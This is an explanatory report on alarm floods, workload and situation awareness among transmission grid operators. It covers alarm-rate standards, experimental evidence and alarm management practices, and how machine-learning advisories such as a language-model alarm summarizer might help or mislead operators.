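# Alarm floods, workload and situation awareness in transmission control rooms, and what they mean for machine-learning advice

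## What transmission operators do and where their attention can fail

The transmission network consists of the high-voltage lines and substations that carry electricity from power stations to local distribution networks. Operators run it around the clock from control rooms. They cannot see the network directly, so they rely on measurements, alarms and computer studies. They act by switching equipment remotely, telephoning power stations or sending out a crew. After some line failures, they may have only minutes to keep another line from overloading.

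Operators do not always know what state their network is in. Panteli and Kirschen, in *Situation awareness in power systems*, name inadequate awareness as a contributing cause of several large disturbances around the world. Laboratories and grid companies now propose to help operators with machine learning (ML), software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. An ML advisory is output from such a tool that informs or recommends but leaves the action to the operator. Whether an advisory helps depends on what operators already do and where they tend to make mistakes.

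### The people on shift

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical mid-sized control room, where a shift supervisor, a lead operator and a second operator work in front of a wallboard that shows a diagram of the whole system. Their desk screens run the energy management system (EMS), the software that gathers measurements, raises alarms and runs network studies. Generators adjust their output automatically to hold the frequency, but people take most other actions, often by giving a spoken instruction that the listener repeats and the speaker confirms. Operators in the United States have usually come from line crews, substations or the power plants of naval vessels, and seldom from university engineering departments.

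A "transmission operator" can be the person at the desk or the organization that employs them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and oversees the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, uses the term for the organization. North America has about 180 of these organizations. NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard requires each one to monitor its own equipment, start a prepared operating plan when a flow or voltage goes beyond its limit, and tell its reliability coordinator what it did.

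North America has 18 reliability coordinators, organizations that each oversee reliability across the areas of several transmission operators. A coordinator reviews planned outages and can refuse them, and the transmission operators must follow its directives. It also sets and monitors the limits whose violation could cause instability or a cascade of failures over a wide area. Operators usually have 15 minutes to clear such a violation, and must cut off customers if nothing else works. The coordinator has this authority because it alone has a complete view of the region.

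### From a substation to a list of contingencies

Control-room displays rely on measurements taken by instruments in substations, such as the power on a line or the position of a circuit breaker (a switch that can interrupt the current). A small computer at the substation, the remote terminal unit, sends these readings to the control center every few seconds. There the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system compares each reading with a threshold and raises an alarm if the reading has crossed it.

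One fault can push many readings over their thresholds at once, so each alarm reports a symptom, and the operator has to work out which alarms belong together. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, and is often defined as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes at one console. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) estimates that transmission operators in Texas ordinarily receive about 1,000 alarms a day, and that they received more than 100,000 a day during the winter storm of February 2021. These estimates are based on the size of the network, not a count of actual alarms, so only their order of magnitude deserves much trust. Spread evenly over the day, they come to about 7 alarms every 10 minutes ordinarily and about 700 during the storm, shared among however many desks receive them.

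Readings also contradict each other. Choi and colleagues give the example of a line that shows a flow of 58 megawatts although the breakers connected to it show as open. Power cannot flow through an open breaker, so the flow reading may be wrong or a breaker's status may be out of date. The state estimator, a program in the EMS, deals with such conflicts by combining all the measurements with a model of the network to compute the most likely voltages and flows everywhere, including places without instruments. It typically finishes within 60 seconds and solves about 99.9% of cases. At one run every five minutes, it would still fail about twice a week.

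Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) starts from the estimator's solution and works through a list of contingencies. A contingency is the loss of a piece of equipment, such as a line, transformer, generator or breaker. For each one, the program removes the equipment from the model, computes how power would flow without it, and compares the result with the limits. The list also includes plausible double losses, such as two lines on the same towers. For a large area like the western half of the continent, a single run can cover more than 9,000 cases.

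RTCA marks a contingency as "harmful" if it would load any equipment above 100% of its rating or push a voltage outside its limits, and as "potentially harmful" if it would load equipment to at least 95% of its rating. Sometimes the calculation finds no solution, either because the model contains an error or because the real network would suffer a voltage collapse. The operator will usually telephone an operations engineer to find out which. Errors in each step carry into the next, so if the model has a breaker in the wrong position, RTCA can report no harmful contingencies even when the real network has some.

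### The assessment every 30 minutes

NERC requires each transmission operator (the organization) and each reliability coordinator to perform a Real-time Assessment at least once every 30 minutes. This is one of the rules that followed the August 2003 blackout in northeastern North America. The assessment must cover the network as it is now and as it would be after a contingency. Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities perform one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model and try again if a program fails.

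The rule does not require any particular software. According to NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), an official guide to compliance, a small organization may be able to use limits that engineers worked out beforehand, as long as it updates them when the network changes. If its RTCA stops solving, it can arrange for the reliability coordinator to make the assessment, or it can load recent data into an offline study. If all telemetry fails, it may have to send staff to important substations to read out the values.

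ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, describes the real-time assessment as a human evaluation of the information that RTCA and the state estimator provide (*Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls*, 2020), so running those programs does not complete it. Yet the standard accepts dated computer logs as evidence that the assessment took place. A log can prove that the program finished at 14:05, but not that anyone at the desk understood the result. An organization will have the same problem with any advisory if it tries to verify from logs alone that operators used it.

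### What can go wrong after a line trip

The operator at that desk needs what is usually called situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines it as having three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, collected remarks from operators in simulator training that fit these levels well. One noted that the frequency had settled at 60.2 hertz (perception). Another saw that all the disconnect switches were open and added, "That's not normal" (understanding). A third expected certain equipment not to trip because a direct-current link stood in between (projection).

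Anderson and colleagues use a fictional training network in which three parallel lines join Seattle and Renton. If line 3 develops a fault and its protective relays open the breakers, its power moves onto other paths, and lines 1 and 2 are each loaded to about 70% of what they can carry without overheating.

The operator must first notice that something has changed. Line 3 turns white on the diagram and the breaker alarms appear in the list, but the operator may miss them while on the telephone or looking at another part of the network, or because the alarms are among fifty others from the same storm. In *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations*, Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues (2007) found that operators often did not use information available from their displays.

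An operator can also see all the relevant information and misinterpret it. At 70%, neither of the remaining lines has crossed a limit, so neither raises an overload alarm. An operator who takes the lack of alarms to mean that all is well has perceived the facts correctly but missed that the corridor has lost its spare capacity. Operators can also misinterpret conflicting data, blaming a strange reading on a broken instrument when the equipment has failed, or the reverse.

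The operator then considers what would happen if line 2 were lost as well. An experienced operator can immediately add the two 70% loadings and estimate 140% on the one remaining line. RTCA calculates 134.8% of the limit. The rough estimate is slightly high, presumably because some of the power would flow through other lines. If both lines were loaded at exactly 70%, the remaining line would pick up 64.8 of the lost 70 percentage points, or about 93%, a share engineers call an outage distribution factor. At either estimated loading, the last line would probably trip too, shifting its load to the rest of the network.

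Projection can fail because nobody asks what would happen next. It can also fail when the network is in an unusual state, because operators doing mental arithmetic may then misjudge the size of a change even if they get its direction right. Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) software has gaps too. If it runs every five minutes, the list on the screen may describe the network as it was before a trip until the next run, unless someone starts one by hand. RTCA also generally does not remove the equipment that would trip because of the first loss, so it computes the overload on the last line, but the operator has to imagine the cascade that would follow.

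Operators must then decide what to do, and one who understands the network well may still choose badly. They prefer measures that cost nothing, such as switching a line or a capacitor, then change generator output, and disconnect customers only in emergencies. They test the plan against the other contingencies and propose it to the reliability coordinator. Fallon found that the three levels of situation awareness did not capture all of this thinking, because operators moved quickly from describing a situation to planning a response and considering what might upset the plan.

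The likelihood of these failures depends on workload, the demand that tasks place on an operator relative to the attention and time available. On a quiet night, three people can give the Seattle–Renton trip their full attention. In an ice storm, operators must divide their attention among that trip, other trips, calls from crews and neighbors, and the next assessment, which is still due.

### What machine learning could add

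Proposals for ML in the control room differ in how much of this work they affect. The most familiar use is forecasting electricity demand and the wind and sun available to meet it over the coming hours. Forecasts help operators with projection, and because each one can soon be compared with what happened, operators can learn how far to trust them. But most ML models forecast worst in extreme weather, as Choi and colleagues point out, and that is when a control room has the least slack.

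Summarizing alarms acts earlier, on perception and comprehension. EPRI's *Real Time Operations*, a list of projects at the Electric Power Research Institute, includes aLLarMa, a prototype that lets people ask a large language model about alarms and operating data. Choi and colleagues suggest that such models could locate an event faster and more accurately than a human operator, but this is so far only a proposal. The main danger of a summary is what it leaves out, because an operator who reads ten lines instead of seven hundred cannot easily tell that an eleventh is missing.

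Tools that recommend actions take over more of the operator's assessment than any other kind, because each recommendation already includes a judgment about what is wrong and what will follow. In a simulated control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Wenskovitch and colleagues tested a tool that proposes remedies for contingencies. Anderson and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that few if any machine-learning tools for contingency analysis were in use in real control rooms. They attribute this to the network's constantly changing layout, which makes it hard to assemble training data that stay valid.

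All three uses are hoped to make operators' work easier. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, suggests that such tools could bring faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. A working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, likewise looked to ML for help with data overload and the mental load on operators. These are expectations, and they call for caution because advice takes time to read and more time to check. Operators gain little if they examine each problem as thoroughly as they would without the advice, and if they save time by no longer checking, they lose a safeguard.

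Critics fear losing that safeguard. Complacency means checking an automated output less often than its actual error rate warrants. Automation bias means following the output despite contrary evidence, or missing an event because the automation did not report it. In the Seattle–Renton case, a summary that left out line 3 could cause even a careful operator to miss it.

The opposite concern is disuse, where operators ignore or switch off a tool that would have helped. Anderson and colleagues describe operators as skeptical of new technology and as wanting extreme consistency, availability and accuracy from it. This suggests they would not readily accept whatever a new tool proposes, but they could still become complacent about one that has been right for a year. PNNL's *Human Factors Research for a Safer, More Reliable Grid* sets the goal as "appropriate trust", and NERC discusses the subject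 in a white paper on AI. Checking whether a control room has reached that goal requires observing operators both when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

### Who has studied these operators

Much of the American research comes from PNNL, which has its own simulated control room, the Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center. Guttromson and colleagues at PNNL drew on interviews and on telephone transcripts from the 2003 blackout. A later PNNL experiment measured how two display tools affected decisions. *Understanding Cognitive and Collaborative Work* is a 2011 field study based on about 90 hours of observing 15 operators in a control center in the western United States. Fallon's training study drew on four utilities. EPRI, NERC and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, where Choi works, have contributed surveys, guidance and prototypes.

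University groups have contributed smaller studies. Üreten, Olatoye and colleagues (2021) mapped the control tasks of transmission operators in *Exploring Electric Transmission Operation with Cognitive Work Analysis Models*, a study they called preliminary. Another group has piloted eye tracking as a measure of situation awareness. Fifteen people in one control center and crews from four utilities are a small sample of a profession spread over some 180 organizations, each with its own displays, procedures and alarm settings. For many questions about reliance on automation, the better evidence comes from pilots and plant operators, and how far it applies to grid operators is a matter of judgment.

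## Counting alarms and reducing a flood

An operator can easily get 15 alarms from what an engineer would call one event. When line 3 between Seattle and Renton trips, the breakers at both ends send an alarm, and so do the relays that opened them. Many lines try to reconnect automatically after a trip, and if the fault is still there, each breaker closes and opens again, which adds four more alarms. The line's voltage reading drops to zero, voltages at nearby substations may sag below their limits, and many systems send another message whenever a reading returns to normal.

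Suppose a storm trips 12 lines in ten minutes and each trip sets off 15 alarms, making 180 in total. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each alarm gets through 20 in that time and would need another 80 minutes for the rest, even if nothing more happened. If software groups the alarms by line, 12 entries remain. Removing alarms without grouping them helps less. Cutting half leaves 90, and cutting three-quarters leaves 45, which is still more than twice what the operator can handle in ten minutes. These numbers are invented, but utilities that have counted their alarms have found floods on a similar scale.

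### Deciding what deserves an alarm

Alarm management usually starts with a written statement of what an alarm is for. EPRI studied alarm management in transmission control centers from 2014 to 2016 through two workshops, two surveys, three site visits and a literature search, and then began case studies at utilities. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the work. Its definition, taken from the international standards for industrial alarms, is that an alarm notifies the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Timely here means anywhere from immediately to within 30 minutes. Since an alarm interrupts the operator on purpose, a message that requires no action should not be an alarm.

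Transmission control centers did not follow that rule. Bhatt and colleagues found that the text scrolling up operators' consoles mixed messages that needed action with routine updates on the state of the network and information that only maintenance staff could use. They recommend showing true alarms in one window and status information in another, and sending maintenance messages straight to maintenance staff. A utility can do this without replacing or upgrading its EMS.

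The written statement, called an alarm philosophy, also specifies who may add or change an alarm and how to assign priorities. The usual target is 5% of alarms at the highest priority, 15% at the middle and 80% at the lowest, since a high-priority label is useful only if few alarms carry it.

### The baseline and the repeat offenders

A utility then has to count its alarms. Bhatt and colleagues advise analyzing at least eight weeks of history, and they include a count from FirstEnergy, the Ohio-based utility whose alarm system failed silently on the day of the 2003 blackout. Over 181 days in 2016 and 2017, one switching desk received 275,565 alarms. FirstEnergy put the average at 786 a day, against an industry target of 150 to 300. The quietest day had 170 alarms and the busiest had 6,467, an average of about 45 every ten minutes. The desk received at least 10 alarms in ten minutes for 26.3%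 of the time, or more than six hours a day.

The 275,565 alarms over 181 days work out to about 1,520 a day, which is almost twice the reported average of 786. The average most likely leaves out return-to-normal messages, which made up almost half of the alarms. If one control room counted these messages and another did not, their totals would differ by a factor of about two even if their operators saw the same thing.

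Logs can mislead by much more than that. *Keeping Up with the Landscape* (Hemmati, Custer and colleagues, 2023) analyzed alarms at the control center where OG&E, an Oklahoma utility, runs its local distribution network. Voltage regulators produced more than a million alarms in January 2023, 92.9% of all those logged, but these came and went so quickly that they never appeared on the operators' screens. Removing them would have cut the logged total by 93% without changing what the operators saw.

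A baseline also shows which few points produce a large share of the alarms. These are called bad actors. At FirstEnergy, one device at one substation generated 34,502 alarms and one transformer alarm accounted for another 24,772, together about a fifth of the total. Many bad actors are chattering alarms, which switch on and off rapidly because a reading hovers around its threshold or a sensor is faulty. Engineers can repair the sensor, or require the reading to stay over the threshold for a few seconds before the alarm sounds. These are the cheapest fixes in alarm management, and the delay carries little risk as long as it is short compared with the time the operator has to respond.

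Messages about failed or restored communications made up another 36% of FirstEnergy's alarms. Operators need to know when a reading is out of date, but most of these messages call for a technician. FirstEnergy's staff concluded that they had been asking operators to decide which alarms to ignore. An operator who is used to ignoring hundreds of messages a day may also ignore one that matters.

### Justifying each alarm

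Rationalization is slower, because people have to go through the remaining alarms one type at a time. For each, they record the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. The International Society of Automation, whose standard ISA-18.2 covers industrial alarms, includes the threshold and priority in the same exercise. For example, a transformer running hot might have lost its cooling fans, and it may trip or be damaged if nobody acts. The operator can shift load away from it within a known time, so the alarm stays. If a substation door is left open, a security guard needs to make a telephone call, so that message can go to the guard.

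Hemmati and colleagues describe this process for OG&E's reclosers, which are switches on distribution lines that open on a fault and then try to close again. One type of recloser could generate alarms from 57 points and another from 45. Equipment specialists discussed each point, and senior operators then checked that the priorities agreed with safe procedure. Only 9 kinds of point remained alarms. The alarm display shows three priorities. The highest needs an immediate response, the next needs immediate analysis to decide how fast to respond, and the lowest can wait up to a day. Everything else goes to a second display.

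The team then applied the new rules to the old logs. For the first type of recloser, the count fell from 2,728 to 1,069 in January and from 184,782 to 1,057 in May. Monthly totals before the change varied by a factor of almost 70, but the number of actionable alarms stayed between about 1,050 and 1,800, so nearly all of the alarms in the worst month required no action from the operator. For the second type, reductions ranged from 97% to 99.3%. Hemmati and colleagues attribute some of the second type's large daily spikes to local weather and lost communications.

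These figures are calculated, since OG&E had not yet put the new displays into service, so they cannot show whether operators would respond faster or miss less. Monthly totals also leave out timing. Spread evenly over May, 1,057 alarms would be about one every 42 minutes, but the same number in one afternoon would still be a flood. A transmission utility should expect smaller reductions in a storm, when more of its alarms report real equipment failures.

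### Suppression, grouping and audit

Some alarms matter only in certain circumstances. For example, a low-voltage alarm on a line is useful if the line should be in service, but not if its breakers have just opened. Suppression rules automatically hide such alarms when they are not useful, while grouping rules collect the consequences of an event under its cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) distinguishes suppressed alarms, which remain available on another display, from filtered alarms, which never reach the operator. The difference matters because designers cannot foresee every disturbance, and an alarm that is redundant in most storms may be important in another. Power Magazine advises against using suppression as an excuse to keep unnecessary alarms.

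Software can also create alarms, and the Commission's review describes rules that raise one when an expected alarm fails to arrive. These rules deserve more attention on the grid than most plans for reducing floods give them. If 12 lines trip and one breaker sticks closed, the group of alarms for that line has 14 entries instead of 15. Someone reading the full list might notice the missing alarm, but once the group is combined into a single entry marked "line tripped", nobody will notice unless the software checks that the group is complete.

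Alarms can stay switched off for more than a year before anyone corrects them. Southwest Power Pool, a reliability coordinator in the central United States, ran its real-time contingency analysis with the alarm flags for certain 345- and 500-kilovolt facilities switched off from January 2016 to May 2017, according to Certrec's *Summary of NERC Penalties*. It self-reported the violation in December 2017. Because people don't complain about a missing alarm as they do about a noisy one, a utility has to compare its live settings with the approved list regularly.

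EPRI's *Improving Distribution Control Center Situational Awareness with New Alarm Management Philosophies* (2020) divides this work into seven steps: benchmarking, developing an alarm philosophy, addressing bad actors, rationalization, auditing changes, real-time methods such as suppression, and working practices to maintain the improvements. Utilities often carry out the first three at the same time. EPRI offered to take a distribution utility through the first four steps as part of a 24-month project for $125,000. Reducing a flood properly therefore takes engineers' and operators' time, even where it needs no new control system.

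Associated Electric Cooperative in Missouri followed nearly the same list, according to *Alarm Management Distilled*, Harrington's 2018 talk at NERC's human performance conference. The slides begin with a damaged insulator string and a startled operator watching alarms scroll past, then show a video of the same event with the cooperative's new alarm settings. Such a replay is a good way to persuade operators and managers. To evaluate the change, the cooperative would also need alarm counts from before and after it, and some measure of what operators noticed in each version.

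### Where the rate limits come from

FirstEnergy measured itself against targets that come from oil refineries, chemical plants and power stations. After an explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned a study, which found similar alarm problems throughout industry, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) based its Publication 191 on that work in 1999, and ISA-18.2 later adopted much the same numbers. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces EEMUA's ratings, which apply to one operator's console. The paper itself fills two gaps in those ratings, at 2 to 5 alarms in steady running and 10 to 20 after an upset.

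| Alarms in 10 minutes | In steady running | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Manageable, but difficult if several alarms need a complex response |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
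| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive; operators will probably abandon the alarm system |

One alarm every ten minutes comes to 144 a day, which the standards round to 150. According to Chemical Engineering, the standards chose this rate because an operator has to detect the alarm, investigate it, choose an action, carry it out and check that it worked, and can do this once every ten minutes without neglecting other duties. Two every ten minutes gives the upper limit of about 300 a day. An article in the same magazine, reprinted by the control-system supplier Emerson, says these targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees, and calls for more human-factors research to validate them.

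The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes after an upset has somewhat better support, although it came after the limit was set. Reising and two colleagues analyzed videos of plant operators in simulator training and estimated that the operators spent an average of 49 seconds on each alarm. Earlier research on workload suggested that people should not be busy for more than 80% of their time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

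Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles. Only two came close to meeting the limit for upsets, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. About a third averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, so the target for steady running is realistic. The companies mostly supplied data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

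On the grid, a daily average is a poor guide because alarms cluster in storms. A desk could receive 150 alarms in one hour, an average of 25 every ten minutes, and still meet the daily target if it received none for the rest of the day. Chemical Engineering gives a similar example from industry, in which alarms averaged 16.5 an hour, under the action limit of 18, but a timeline showed long periods of unacceptable performance. A utility can use 150 to 300 alarms a day as a goal for quiet days. For storms, it should report the share of ten-minute periods in flood at each desk, the highest alarm rate and how long the backlog lasted.

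The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes describes how much one person can do, and bad weather does not increase that. Some utilities will object that the limit is impossible for the grid, and as a performance target it may be. A process plant in serious trouble can usually shut down, but grid operators have to keep the network running through a storm that can bring new faults for hours. If a storm will bring 180 alarms every ten minutes and each takes 30 seconds to handle, a utility needs either nine people to deal with them individually or a way to group them.

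### What the experiments found

Researchers at Louisiana State University tested alarm-rate limits on a pipeline simulator for the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation suppliers. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) had 39 volunteers each work through ten scenarios, at five alarm rates and with two displays, one listing alarms by time and the other by priority. The volunteers were students, and the rates were 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* Response times did not differ between the rates up to 10 alarms but rose sharply at 20, though less sharply with the priority display. The journal version, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

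Professional operators could handle more alarms. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. Their responses slowed significantly when the rate rose from 25 to 30. Grouping alarms by priority gave slightly better averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few of the alarms had high priority, which may have left the grouped display little to improve.

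Chemical Processing reports that the operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. If 30 alarms arrive in ten minutes, an operator who needs 26 seconds for each can answer only 23. The backlog then grows by about 7 every ten minutes, or about 40 over an hour. The operators kept up with the important alarms by letting low-priority ones wait, but they had little else to do. Grid operators in a storm have other work, so 20 to 25 alarms in ten minutes is better treated as a ceiling for them than as a target.

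It is less certain whether reducing the number of alarms improves performance. A study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland on a full simulator in Norway. Each crew completed 16 trials, with one simple and one complex scenario for each of eight combinations of alarm display and processing. Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about 50%, and removing redundant ones as well cut it by about 75%. The operators preferred the largest reduction, but the crews handled every disturbance effectively with all the designs. There were few significant differences between the designs in plant performance, task performance, situation awareness or workload.

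The researchers concluded that the alarm systems were all fairly good, and that the crews could find what they needed on other displays when the alarms did not help. Six crews are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit. But earlier experiments that the Commission reviews also had mixed results. In one, seven crews used a system that removed half the alarms. Detection fell from 81% for events early in a scenario to 51% for late ones, and filtering did little to prevent the decline. In another, nine crews of three identified the first malfunction no faster when software prioritized the alarms, but found a second malfunction sooner in three of four scenarios.

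That last result could matter a good deal on the grid, where the danger in a storm is often a second or third failure that happens while everyone is busy with the first. Researchers need to replicate it with grid operators before a utility relies on it, particularly because the experiment with seven crews found no such benefit for late events.

A chemical-plant experiment showed more clearly that fewer alarms can reduce workload without improving performance. Eleven operators at a Canadian ethylene plant responded to a simulated compressor trip while a valve that their display showed as closed was open. They saw about 250 alarms in some runs and about 5 in others. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021) says that the operators reported a much lower workload with 5 alarms. But the plant burned off (flared) about the same amount of gas before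 they identified the faulty valve. Flaring fell when software took over most of the control actions, reducing them from about 120 to 8. The article claims broad improvements from both techniques, but for alarm reduction alone the results support only the lower workload. The operators also knew in advance that a valve would fail, which may have made them look for it however many alarms they had.

The evidence on displays is more consistent. Nuclear operators in the Commission's experiment found scrolling message lists useful when there were few alarms but abandoned them when there were many. Fixed panels, where each alarm always lights up in the same place, worked better early in a disturbance because operators could recognize a pattern. In an earlier study, 24 chemical-plant trainees also performed worse with a sequential list than with a fixed arrangement, and the gap widened as alarms became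 more frequent. Operators still wanted the list afterwards to work out the order of events.

This should transfer well to transmission control rooms, since many of them rely on the kind of alarm list that operators elsewhere gave up on. The measured capacity of 20 to 25 alarms in ten minutes probably transfers roughly, with an allowance for operators' other work. Rules for grouping alarms transfer least. Engineers can write down the expected pattern for a reactor trip because it produces much the same alarms each time, but a transmission network's layout changes with every outage, and a storm can cause several unrelated faults at once.

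### Letting a machine summarize the alarms

Machine learning is appealing here because it might recognize groups of alarms that nobody has written rules for. EPRI's aLLarMa, the prototype for asking a language model about alarms, is an early attempt. Singhvi (2025) explains in *Control Center of the Future* that it combines alarms and network data in a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the connections between them. The language model turns an operator's question into a database query, then converts the matching records into a short answer with tables or graphics.

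Singhvi acknowledges several difficulties. Alarm texts are full of abbreviations that a general model does not recognize, and they are stored separately from the network model needed to interpret them. Each utility's data differ, so a solution for one may not work for another. Utilities cannot send network data to outside companies to train the most capable models, and the models they can run themselves are weaker. A model may also invent an answer, so operators need references that let them check it.

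As of October 2025, aLLarMa was at an early stage, with a first online version that displayed chattering alarms. This is a sensible place to start, because an engineer looking for bad-actor alarms has time to check the answer, and an incomplete answer does not harm the network. Singhvi reports no trial with operators and no measured time savings.

In the storm example, going through all 180 alarms at 30 seconds each would take 90 minutes. A summary that sorted them into 12 groups could cut this to 6 minutes at the same pace, but a group needs more thought than a single alarm. At the 49 seconds that plant operators needed, 12 groups would take almost ten minutes, so even a perfect summary would keep one operator fully occupied. If the operator opened each group to check its 15 alarms, most of the saving would disappear.

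Now suppose a 181st alarm reports a transformer overheating at a substation where two of the lines end, and the summary groups it with one of the line trips. The operator sees 12 lines out of service and starts restoring them, perhaps putting more load on the transformer. In aLLarMa's design, this error could occur if the model wrote too narrow a query, such as one that covers only lines, or dropped a record when shortening the result. References would help the operator verify the alarms that the answer mentions, but not find the missing transformer alarm.

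The full list can hide the transformer alarm too. An operator who reads 20 of 181 alarms in ten minutes, in no particular order, has only an 11% chance of reaching it. But an operator with 161 unread alarms at least knows that the picture is incomplete. In a well-run control room, the summary should instead be compared with a prioritized list, because rationalization would have given the transformer alarm a high priority and put it near the top.

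Suppression rules have the same weakness, but they make the same mistake every time, so engineers can find it in a replay and correct it. A language model may include an alarm in one run and omit it in the next, so engineers would need to test it on the same storm repeatedly. The number of different storms tested also matters. In the Commission's nuclear experiment, operators identified no important information that processing had removed in any of the 16 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with losses in as many as about one in six scenarios.

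The experiments suggest that operators would welcome a summary and feel that it reduced their workload, but would not necessarily find the fault sooner. Operators are likely to be most complacent in a storm, since crews who stopped scrolling through alarm lists under pressure would probably not open the full list to check a summary either. But if they later discovered even one omission, they might stop using the tool altogether.

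A link to the full list is therefore a weak safeguard. It would be safer to show the highest-priority alarms on a separate display that the model cannot alter, and to have ordinary software compare the number of alarms received with the number in the summary. In the storm example, that software would compare the 181 alarms received with the 180 expected in the summary (12 groups of 15), and show the extra alarm on its own line.

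## Working out what operators need to know and showing it on displays

An alarm draws the operator's attention to a problem, but the operator has to use other screens to find out how serious it is and what to do. Designers can easily fill those screens with whatever data the EMS holds. Stagg Systems' *Human-factors review of electric-power-dispatch control centers*, written for EPRI when operators still used cathode-ray monitors, concluded that control centers had to convert more of their data into meaningful information.

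Which information is meaningful depends on the decision, so researchers first identify the decisions operators have to make, then work out what operators need to know for each one, and only then design the screen.

### From goals to a list of information

The usual method is goal-directed task analysis. Researchers interview operators about their goals, then the decisions each goal requires, and finally what they need to know for each decision. They ask about the work rather than the existing screens, so the results can include information that no screen shows. They then sort these information needs by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Connors, Endsley and Jones studied situation awareness in transmission and distribution companies in 2007. *The Use of Eye Tracking as a Measure of Situation Awareness* (Gooris, Peres and colleagues, 2022) lists their paper among several that together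 produced such an analysis for transmission operators.

The Seattle–Renton trip shows how the method works. One of the operator's goals is to keep every line within its limit even if another line fails. After line 3 trips, the operator has to decide whether to reduce the flow now or leave it alone. To decide, the operator needs to know that lines 1 and 2 are loaded to 70% (perception), how much spare capacity the corridor has left (understanding) and that the last line would reach 134.8% if one more tripped (projection).

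In the training network that Anderson and colleagues use, the diagram shows the 70% loadings as thick green bars, while the projected loading of 134.8% appears in a separate contingency-analysis window. The list of needs suggests putting the projected loading on the diagram next to the line. Asking operators whether they like the diagram would not reveal this change.

Nasser-Dine criticizes goal-directed task analysis as broad, conceptual and generic. An entry such as "line loading" does not specify which of several hundred lines matters first, or what loading would change the operator's mind, so two analysts could agree on every entry and still design very different screens.

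Work domain analysis starts from the network instead of the operator's goals. It describes what the network is for, the functions it has to perform and the equipment that performs them. Tran, Hilliard and Jamieson (2017), in *Keeping the Lights On Across the Continent*, built one from interviews, focus groups and observations, and used it to determine what information operators need when they monitor wider areas. Uncharted's *Work Domain Analysis of Electric Transmission Networks and Operation* describes a similar model, based on the distinctions that experts at a North American transmission operator and reliability coordinator use. This approach should work better for events that nobody thought to ask about in an interview, since the network's functions stay the same whatever fails. But it is little help in working out the order in which a person under time pressure wants the information.

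### How experienced operators decide

To find that order, researchers have to study how people decide when they have little time. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and found that experienced commanders seldom compared options. They recognized the situation as similar to an earlier one, thought of one response that might work, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they considered another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. According to Anderson and colleagues, grid operators also decide this way, whereas power-system engineers and optimization software compare several alternatives and choose the best by a numerical criterion.

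Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, adapted Klein's model to the grid. In their version, the operator notices cues, such as a breaker symbol, a change in flow or a remark on the telephone, and recognizes a pattern in them. The pattern brings to mind mental models (knowledge of how the network behaves, such as that switching in a capacitor raises the voltage nearby) and action scripts (responses learned from experience). The operator then runs a mental simulation, once to check that the explanation fits the cues and again to check that the planned action would work.

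The first check can be brief or long. Experienced people look for gaps and conflicts in their explanation when the stakes are high and they have time. In familiar situations they may act as soon as they recognize a pattern, while less experienced operators may follow a written procedure. When a problem fits no pattern they know, even experts have to reason it out, which is slow.

Greitzer and Podmore illustrate the model with a restoration exercise. After a blackout, two parts of a network, West and Central, are running separately. To reconnect them, the operators first have to bring the voltages on the two sides of a breaker close together. The voltage is too high at West's Homer substation and too low at Central's Moses substation.

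The operators first ask for more reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage, from a generator at Locher in a third area called East. The voltage near the generator rises and the breakers at both ends of the connecting line show as closed, but the flow on the line does not change. That conflict is the important cue. Someone goes to look and finds that one breaker is open and a faulty microswitch has been indicating that it is closed. So the two areas were never connected, and the generator could not have helped.

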